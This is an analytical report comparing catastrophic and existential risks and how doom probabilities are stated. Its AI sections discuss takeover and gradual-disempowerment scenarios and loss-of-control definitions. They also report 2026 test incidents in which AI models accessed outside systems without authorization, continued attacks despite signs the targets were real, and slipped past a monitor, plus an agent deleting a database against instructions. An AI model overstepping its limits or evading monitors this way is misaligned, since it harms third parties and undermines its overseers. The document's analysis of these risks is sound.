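The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a good guide to how much harm a natural disease can do to an industrial world. Estimates of the death toll range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or roughly 1 to 5 percent of the people then alive. The same share today would be about 80 to 400 million people. The pandemic counts as a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's benchmark but not by the Global Challenges Foundation's.

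A natural disease could cause human extinction by itself only if it reached nearly everyone and killed or sterilized nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008. He thinks a pandemic could more plausibly contribute to human extinction in combination with other disasters.

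The limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated is less reassuring about diseases than about asteroids, because human activity affects how a virus spreads but not how hard an asteroid strikes. For this reason ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with the dangers linked to human activity. Viruses spread through contact between people, so air travel makes a global catastrophe from disease more likely than the ancient record would suggest, though the most isolated people would still be hard to infect.

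History is a weaker guide to diseases that somebody has altered or designed, because there is no record of past cases to draw on. Advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment needed to make dangerous agents, and some governments ran large biological weapons programs before an international convention banned such weapons. Experts disagree widely about how much risk this creates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judge the chance of full extinction from an engineered agent extremely low, though they don't rule it out, while Ord's estimate for the century is as high as 1 in 30.

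ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues in which disease could cause civilization to collapse. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so destructively that supplies of food, water and power fail and law enforcement breaks down. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease infects most of humanity before causing symptoms. Neither scenario fully explains how humanity would go extinct.

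Mirror bacteria might avoid some of the obstacles that limit ordinary diseases. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating such organisms. They argued that mirror bacteria would probably resist the predators that eat ordinary bacteria, and would escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants.

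If the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria are right, these organisms could spread through the environment without infected people to carry them, and could also attack the crops and livestock that survivors would depend on. This makes the case for extinction stronger than in most plague scenarios. But mirror bacteria were hypothetical when the biologists issued their warning, so the argument relies on inferences from ordinary bacteria and immune systems. Those inferences were enough for the group to oppose the research, but not enough to estimate the probability of extinction reliably.

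### Nuclear war and the dispute over smoke

The death toll from a nuclear war might depend mainly on how high the smoke rose. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot can stay in the stratosphere, above most weather, for years. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated more than 5 billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States that sent a great deal of soot into the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues predict that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely.

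Congress asked the US National Academies to review this research. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), includes no modeling of its own. It traces the effects of detonations through fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society to identify where the evidence is weakest. It finds that uncertainty accumulates at each step and is especially large for the fires and the human response.

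Researchers know little about how a modern city would burn. Fires in past wars may not show how cities would burn today, because building materials and safety standards have changed. A blast might put out some flames, but it could also leave smoldering rubble that starts larger fires. Scientists also don't know how much of the soot would wash out in rain before reaching the stratosphere. They have little research on how crops would respond to sudden cooling, because most models cover gradual warming.

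The committee also found that many earlier studies assumed unrealistically large wars, in which countries used tens of thousands of powerful warheads or their entire arsenals. It thought the use of about half an arsenal was more likely, and proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the number of warheads worldwide fell from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. Estimates based on a Cold War arsenal may therefore be a poor guide to a war today.

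None of this refutes nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether enough would. The Academies' committee mostly avoided choosing between the studies and recommended that research groups compare their models systematically. Its review excluded radioactive fallout, so it provides no evidence for or against the claim that fallout would kill everyone.

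Ross attributes the disagreement to where scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories have doubted it. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it. The weapons physicist Edward Teller called him a propagandist, but his scientific objection was that nobody could know the effects with confidence. Ross suspects the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear arsenal still influences their judgment.

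That is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce. Ross accepts that their criticism isn't always dubious and that neither side has been politically neutral. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

The dispute matters less for the risk of extinction than it seems to. If 5 billion people died, 3.3 billion would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-1960s. Even if the war killed 7.5 billion, half again as many as Xia and colleagues estimate, about 800 million would survive the period their estimate covers.

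The Academies' committee warned that cooling could persist for decades after the smoke cleared, and survivors of a nuclear war would have lost much of their industry and trade. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects such a war to leave humanity less able to handle later threats, such as an asteroid that a healthier civilization could have diverted. A claim that nuclear war will end humanity needs evidence about these later dangers, because the estimate of 5 billion deaths doesn't include them.

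Members of the National Academies committee urged researchers to look more at the range of possible outcomes and less at extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Some climate researchers have instead urged their own field to look more at extreme cases.

### Climate change and its worst cases

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have studied the worst cases too little to know how bad they could be, partly because international targets focus attention on 1.5 and 2 °C of warming and partly because climate scientists try not to sound alarmist. It doesn't give a higher estimate of the chance of extinction.

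Their case begins with uncertainty about the climate itself. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18 percent chance that the warming would exceed 4.5 °C. In one model, certain low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, around three times today's level, and the world warms by another 8 °C. The model's developers stress its uncertainties.

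Kemp and colleagues then give four reasons why warming might lead to a global catastrophe:

- Climate change played some part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and in all five mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars and outbreaks of disease.
- Several smaller problems, such as crop failures and economic losses, could combine and bring down systems around the world.
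- It could leave humanity less able to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

One map of extreme heat shows that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion would do so by 2070. This is evidence of enormous potential suffering and migration, but it doesn't show that those places would become uninhabitable, let alone the rest of the world.

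They define an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant *contributor* to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could meet that definition by making wars more likely, even if warming alone could never kill everyone. The term can therefore easily mislead readers, for example if a headline replaces "extinction threat" with "climate change could wipe us out."

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that the worst cases already receive plenty of attention. They found that two very-high-emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in recent United Nations reports on climate impacts. A more plausible pessimistic scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. They cite projections that this would reduce the world's economic output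 by roughly 2 to 15 percent, though the world would probably still be much richer than it is today. They also worry that apocalyptic predictions can do harm, as when fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilizations and abortions in several countries.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) say that their critics confuse high warming with catastrophe. A fragile society could collapse with less warming than a resilient one might endure. They describe five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. They calculate that if each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe across all five is still 5 percent.

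The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one bad result in any layer is enough to cause catastrophe. If catastrophe required bad results in all five, the same 1 percent chances would make its probability 1 in 10 billion. Neither assumption is realistic. Very high emissions would do less harm if the climate responded weakly, and a fragile society might collapse without extreme warming. The 5 percent is therefore only an illustration, and it refers to catastrophe rather than extinction.

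Kemp and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that counting mentions of high-emission scenarios doesn't measure research on collapse. A study can assume 5 °C of warming and still examine only crop yields. Burgess and colleagues have the better argument about emissions, since Kemp and colleagues accept that the highest pathways look unlikely, though they reply that temperatures could still rise as far if the climate responds more strongly or emissions continue longer.

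The dispute reached a much larger audience on October 28, 2025, when Gates (2025) published *Three tough truths about climate*. He argued that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise" and that people will be able to thrive in most places for the foreseeable future. He criticized the "doomsday view" that climate change will "decimate civilization" within a few decades. He expects 2 to 3 °C of warming by 2100 and wants governments to judge climate policies by how much they improve lives, especially in poor countries.

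Gates set out to refute a view about decimation, but his reply is about humanity's demise, which would mean the loss of everyone. To decimate a population originally meant to kill a tenth of it, and Kemp and colleagues use "global decimation risk" for the chance of losing at least 10 percent of the world's people along with severe disruption of vital systems. Someone can be confident that humanity will survive and still worry about decimation.

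At a discussion a week later, transcribed in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe agreed with Gates about extinction, saying she had never seen a scientific paper that predicted it from climate change in this century or the next couple. But she called his argument a straw man, because scientists warn of growing suffering instead. *Climate Endgame* doesn't contradict her, since it examines whether climate change could eventually lead to extinction but doesn't predict that it will. Her colleague Zeke Hausfather called extinction a "ridiculously high bar" for deciding whether a problem matters, and pointed out that poverty and war don't meet it either.

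In *Nature*, Mann (2025) criticized both Gates and people who say it is too late to act. He quoted the late climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who called "end of the world" and "good for you" the two least likely outcomes of climate change. Mann expects about 3 °C of warming under current policies, and thinks 4 to 5 °C is plausible by the end of the century if countries abandon their efforts. Warming of 3 °C already meets Kemp and colleagues' definition of extreme climate change, and the top of Gates's range only just reaches it.

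Researchers still disagree about whether climate change threatens civilization. The geographer Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, sided with Gates and described climate change as a real but relative risk, not an existential one. Joe Romm, Mann's colleague at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed. MasterResource, a blog that opposes him, quotes him as saying that warming could well "decimate civilization" and that Gates's proposals would make this more likely. To classify that outcome as an existential catastrophe, Romm's side would also need to show that civilization couldn't recover.

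ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that pollution, soil erosion and the loss of species could make civilization considerably less resilient, but he finds it implausible that they would directly cause full extinction.

### The five hazards compared

The second column of the table lists outcomes that people can reasonably present as established dangers. Those in the third column are only possibilities.

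| Hazard | Worst outcome with good evidence | Worst outcome not excluded | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Global catastrophe after an impact of more than a kilometer | Extinction after an impact of about ten kilometers | Whether some people would survive the largest impacts |
| Volcanoes | Global catastrophe after a very large eruption | Extinction, most plausibly from flood basalts over a very long period | How often the largest eruptions occur, and how well modern civilization would cope |
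| Natural pandemics | Global catastrophe that kills 1 to 5% of humanity, as in 1918 | Extinction in combination with other disasters | How far our ancestors' survival is a guide to a connected world |
| Engineered agents | Global catastrophe, by comparison with natural pandemics | Extinction | Whether any agent could reach and kill nearly everyone |
| Nuclear war | Global catastrophe, with tens of millions of deaths or more in a large war | Famine that kills over 5 billion, then unrecoverable collapse or extinction through later disasters | How much soot would reach the stratosphere |
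| Climate change | Global catastrophe through heat, hunger, disease and displacement | Unrecoverable collapse, or extinction in combination with other disasters | How likely collapse is, and whether scientists neglect the worst cases |

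## Classifying catastrophes caused by AI

AI is harder to classify than an asteroid or a war because it can contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. People can use it to make another hazard worse, for example to help them develop a biological weapon. An AI system can also be the hazard itself, if it pursues an aim that conflicts with human survival and nobody can stop it. Or AI could gradually take over running companies and governments until people lose their say over the future, without any single disaster marking the change.

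This makes it easy to count the same catastrophe twice. An engineered pandemic planned with an AI's help belongs on lists of both pandemics and AI disasters. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 2 percent, with half of that coming from attacks that depend on AI. Another puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent and includes the same attacks. Adding the two figures gives 5 percent, but the combined risk is about 4 percent. Growiec and Prettner avoid this overlap by leaving out misuse.

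### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer, who led the study with Lathrop and Moon, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They suspected that people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all, and they tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to cause human extinction, and did not count the collapse of civilization as enough.

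They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because there aren't enough warheads to target everywhere people live or to contaminate all the farmland.

Disease was a plausible extinction threat. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and an AI could help it spread worldwide. But some communities would isolate themselves once they learned of the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too to cause extinction.

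The team found that climate change caused by carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could, but an AI would have to get them produced on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The result for the hypothesis is mixed. Two of the three routes remained possible in theory, and Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a threat can be plausible without being conclusive.

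The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The most debatable item is the need for an explicit objective. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips, including people. The RAND requirement fits deliberate attacks better than it fits cases like this, where extinction is a side effect of the AI's goal.

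The chance that an AI deliberately kills everyone is the chance that one tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The RAND team examined only whether an AI could succeed, and did not estimate how likely that was. Anyone who cites the study as proof that the overall risk is low is relying on their own estimates of both chances.

Critics replied that an AI more capable than people would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. They are right that three methods can't represent the total risk. However, they did not describe a fourth way to kill everyone, and most other methods would also have difficulty reaching isolated survivors.

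They also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people, and then cause extinction later by any means. Their example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, before the Netherlands surrendered. The comparison leaves out the German army that had already invaded, so it doesn't explain how an AI would gain such power. The Dutch also regained their independence five years later with the help of outside armies, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to help. A study of direct killing can therefore miss a route to extinction that begins with a loss of control.

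### Sudden takeovers and slow declines

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" type, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the "accumulative" type, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative type to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

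Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Propaganda and faked evidence have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments keep their citizens under constant surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually treat such problems as social harms, separate from existential risk. She argues that together they could become existential.

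The distinction is about how a catastrophe happens, so it isn't enough to classify the outcome. Unemployment, propaganda and power cuts might explain why a society collapsed, but not why its survivors could never rebuild.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that need not involve a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for more than a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't.

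Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would have less to fear from revolt or mutiny, and all of this could happen without an AI plotting against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even get richer, but they steadily lose influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential.

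They have a reasonable explanation of why the loss might last. Past regimes did terrible things, but all of them relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state that ran on AI could survive without meeting those needs. This explanation depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role, including those involving physical force. If a government still needed human engineers or soldiers, those people would keep some power over it.

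*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People organize, form opposing movements and fight over new technologies, so a society that saw itself losing control would be unlikely to move toward catastrophe without resistance. Fear of AI could also change events, much as a rumor that a bank is about to fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and make it fail.

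This is a good reason to doubt any smooth extrapolation from present trends, but it's partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would need the state more while it needed them less. They also warn that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't.

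It is uncertain whether these pressures would defeat opposition everywhere and permanently. Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would succeed, and a serious conflict over AI could create its own dangers.

### What "loss of control" covers

Policymakers use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report applies the term only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. That could count as loss of control under the European definition, but not under the Safety Report's.

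Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues separate deviations from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from an American government assessment of national-level disasters.

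To develop these categories, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its cost. Four of these ended in extinction, and the other eight included pandemics, a major war and failures of vital infrastructure. Even the least costly would cost about $30 billion, so none of the 12 counted as a deviation.

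The four extinction scenarios make up a third of the sample, but that doesn't mean a third of all loss-of-control scenarios end in extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which may have made those scenarios more likely to pass their test. The proportion also doesn't measure how probable any of the scenarios are.

They left human disempowerment out of the study because they considered its nature too uncertain. Their method would also have been poorly suited to it, because they use economic damage to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt, and in relative disempowerment the economy may be booming. People could permanently lose control of their future without any measured damage. Some outcomes short of strict loss of control may therefore be unrecoverable.

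### Which AI outcomes count as existential

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment in one classification. Disempowerment counts only if people have no realistic way of regaining their influence, so handing decisions to AI isn't enough while people can still change the arrangement. Neither a low chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a certain date proves that a collapse is irreversible.

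Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts. In slightly simplified notation,

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is any of the three end states, and *C* is a civilization-scale disaster caused by AI. *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three end states if *C* happens. The last term covers existential catastrophes, such as gradual disempowerment, that occur without *C*.

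Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilization-scale disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance of leading to an existential end state. The existential risk from disasters is then 1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without a disaster, the total existential risk is 3 percent. An analyst who considered only disasters would miss two-thirds of that total, while someone who quoted the 10 percent as existential risk would give a figure more than three times too high.

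The main classifications compare as follows:

| Source | Outcome | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive: a sudden event causes extinction or unrecoverable decline | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative: smaller harms lead to unrecoverable collapse | Yes, but the smaller harms alone are not |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Relative disempowerment: people may be rich but have little influence | If permanent, though people who value only well-being may disagree |
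| Kulveit and colleagues | Absolute disempowerment: people struggle to meet basic needs | If permanent |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded loss of control | No, as long as people contain it and recover |
| Stix and colleagues | Strict loss of control | Yes |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | Yes |

### Toby Walsh's five scenarios

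In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the AI professor Toby Walsh listed five ways AI might kill everyone, though only some of them end in extinction. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he orders them roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable.

| Scenario | End state | What the scenario leaves unexplained |
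|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence uses a method we can't imagine | Extinction, by assumption | How any of it would happen |
| An AI turns everything into paperclips | Extinction | How the AI gets the power to do it |
| An AI makes and releases a biological weapon | Global catastrophe, or possibly extinction | How the disease reaches and kills nearly everyone |
| An AI starts a nuclear war | Global catastrophe | How the survivors would die |
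| AI divides people until society breaks down | Collapse, which may be recoverable | Why nobody could rebuild, or why everyone would die |

Walsh objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. He writes that factories need planning permission and that protesters and courts would get in the way. He is right to distinguish the two, but planning rules would stop only an AI that obeyed them or that people could force to obey them. The scenario assumes that nobody can stop the AI, so the argument should be about whether an AI could become unstoppable.

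On biological weapons, Walsh says that viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly. This tendency has serious exceptions, such as smallpox, which spread from person to person and killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it. The tendency also describes viruses that evolved naturally, so it is weaker evidence about designed ones. Walsh's claim that it would be remarkably hard to kill everyone with a new virus is more defensible.

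He estimates that today's nuclear weapons could perhaps kill half of humanity, mainly through famine. That would leave more than 4 billion people alive, so by his own estimate this scenario doesn't belong on a list of ways to kill everyone.

Walsh considers the breakdown of society the most likely of the five. In his scenario, job losses, misinformation, political division and artificial companions that damage human relationships eventually leave us unable to support human life "at any scale". Taken literally, that means extinction. The problems he lists could plausibly damage a society, but he doesn't explain how they would kill farmers and herders who depend little on it. Without that explanation, the scenario is closer to the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

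The order of the list can also mislead. A vague category often covers more possibilities than a precise one, so a category's vagueness is no reason to think it improbable. Walsh has a better reason for ranking the unimaginable method last, because superintelligence may still be some distance away. He admits, though, that AI's recent success with a famous mathematical problem makes this less comforting.

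The article is about how AI might kill us, so understandably none of its five scenarios ends with people alive, comfortable and permanently powerless. But this means that refuting all five would not address gradual disempowerment.

### What the 2026 security incidents prove

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem with its own models on July 21.

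In Anthropic's tests, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a practice target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The four cases involved seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing their task. Researchers reran parts of the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence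 was unambiguous. In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers repeated the situation.

The incidents prove that AI models can take harmful actions against real systems, over many hours, without anyone having intended those systems to be targets. This had been a hypothetical step in many stories about AI. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the four things that RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to cause extinction:

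| Requirement for causing extinction | What happened in the four incidents |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | The models pursued only the exercises they had been given |
| Control of dangerous physical systems | They gained access to computer systems and data |
| Persuading people to help, and hiding its actions | Anthropic found no attempt at concealment |
| Operating without people | Each model worked alone in a test that people had set up |

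The incidents look like deviations by Stix and colleagues' standards, since Anthropic reports nothing close to $1.4 billion in damage. They could count as loss of control under the European definition, because the models did not reliably do what people wanted. They would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition of that report said current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

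Evidence about one step should still change an estimate of the whole chain. Suppose someone gave a 25 percent chance to an AI attacking real systems without permission, and a 1 percent chance to the complete scenario that includes this step. If the attack is now certain and nothing else changes, the scenario's probability rises to 4 percent. That is four times higher, but the scenario remains unlikely because the other steps are still uncertain.

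The incidents may also affect estimates of those other steps. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Both findings are reasons to be less confident that people would notice a more dangerous system in time.

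Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world, and 30 percent is still a high rate for such an action.

The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The search covered many kinds of work, and an initial scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, so four in 481 million would be a misleading rate. The simulated tests are better evidence of the relevant rate, which is how often a model attacks when it has the opportunity.

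Anthropic was investigating its own products, so it also gave the evaluation organization METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence in the four incidents that models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Such evidence would support later steps toward a takeover much more strongly.

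## Checking what a doom probability measures

A probability attached to a doom claim may be a count of past events, the output of a model or one person's degree of belief. It may also summarize a survey, either as a typical answer or as the share of people who answered above some level. These numbers look alike in print, but they support different conclusions:

| Kind of number | Example | What it can support |
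|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | Four large pandemics began in the past 100 years | A forecast of similar events, if conditions haven't changed much |
| Model output | A particle collider has less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth | A conclusion as reliable as the model and its inputs |
| Degree of belief | One researcher gives extinction from AI a 50% chance | A description of what that person thinks, which is evidence if they have good reasons or a good record |
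| Survey median or mean | AI researchers' median answer is 5% | A summary of what the respondents believe |
| Share above a level | 38% of AI researchers give a very bad outcome at least a 10% chance | An estimate of how common that level of worry is |

A reader also needs to know which outcome the number refers to, the period, whether it covers one cause or all of them, and any conditions. People who give their own estimates often leave some of this out. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman cites estimates of extinction risk by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two more estimates, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

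| Person | Estimate | End state | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | None given | None given |
| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | None given |

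Williams's estimate is the highest, but it is conditional. If he thought that regulation or a slowdown had a 50 percent chance of happening and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 percent, lower than Irving's. Amodei and Bengio may have had extinction in mind, but their words also cover a disaster that most people survive.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Amodei and Bengio in a single list with nine other people, whose estimates run from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. It acknowledges that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. The people at the two ends of the list surely disagree about AI, but the others' estimates may differ partly because they were answering different questions.

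### Past frequencies and models

The word "probability" can mean how often something happens over many trials or how strongly somebody believes that it will happen. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calls the first sense frequentist and the second Bayesian. A Bayesian probability changes as the person learns more.

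Many forecasts of real disasters mix the two. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, wanted the chance that a pandemic would kill more than about a million people within ten years. Adjusted for population, deaths had passed that level in 12 of the past 100 years. Those years fell into only four separate stretches, so the forecasters used 4 percent a year:

1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰ = 33.5%

Using all 12 years would have given 72 percent, because each year of a long pandemic would have counted as a new pandemic. The forecasters then listed reasons to go lower, such as better treatments and the lessons of COVID-19, and reasons to go higher, such as antibiotic resistance and public reluctance to accept restrictions again. Adjusting the 33.5 percent frequency for such reasons turns it into a degree of belief.

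Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past frequency. Instead, they use models to estimate it from events that have happened. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Two of the estimates concerned the risk that research on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that safeguards then fail to contain it. Their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million because they used different inputs.

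Even a model based on real data can leave a wide range of probabilities. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". They also found that people who study existential risk often keep quoting estimates based on poor methods when better ones exist. Some of the 67 estimates were for extinction, others for the collapse of civilization or a global catastrophe, and some didn't specify how bad the event would be.

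### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, collected estimates under stricter conditions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and involved 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others.

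The organizers gave each end state a number. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so it didn't require everyone to die. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Group and end state caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
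| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Changing only the end state cuts the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 to less than a fifth and the experts' to a quarter. It cuts the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 to a hundredth. Changing the period makes an even larger difference, since the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was 3,800 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030.

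The end state can also change which danger looks greatest. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they gave it only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that AI ranks higher for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

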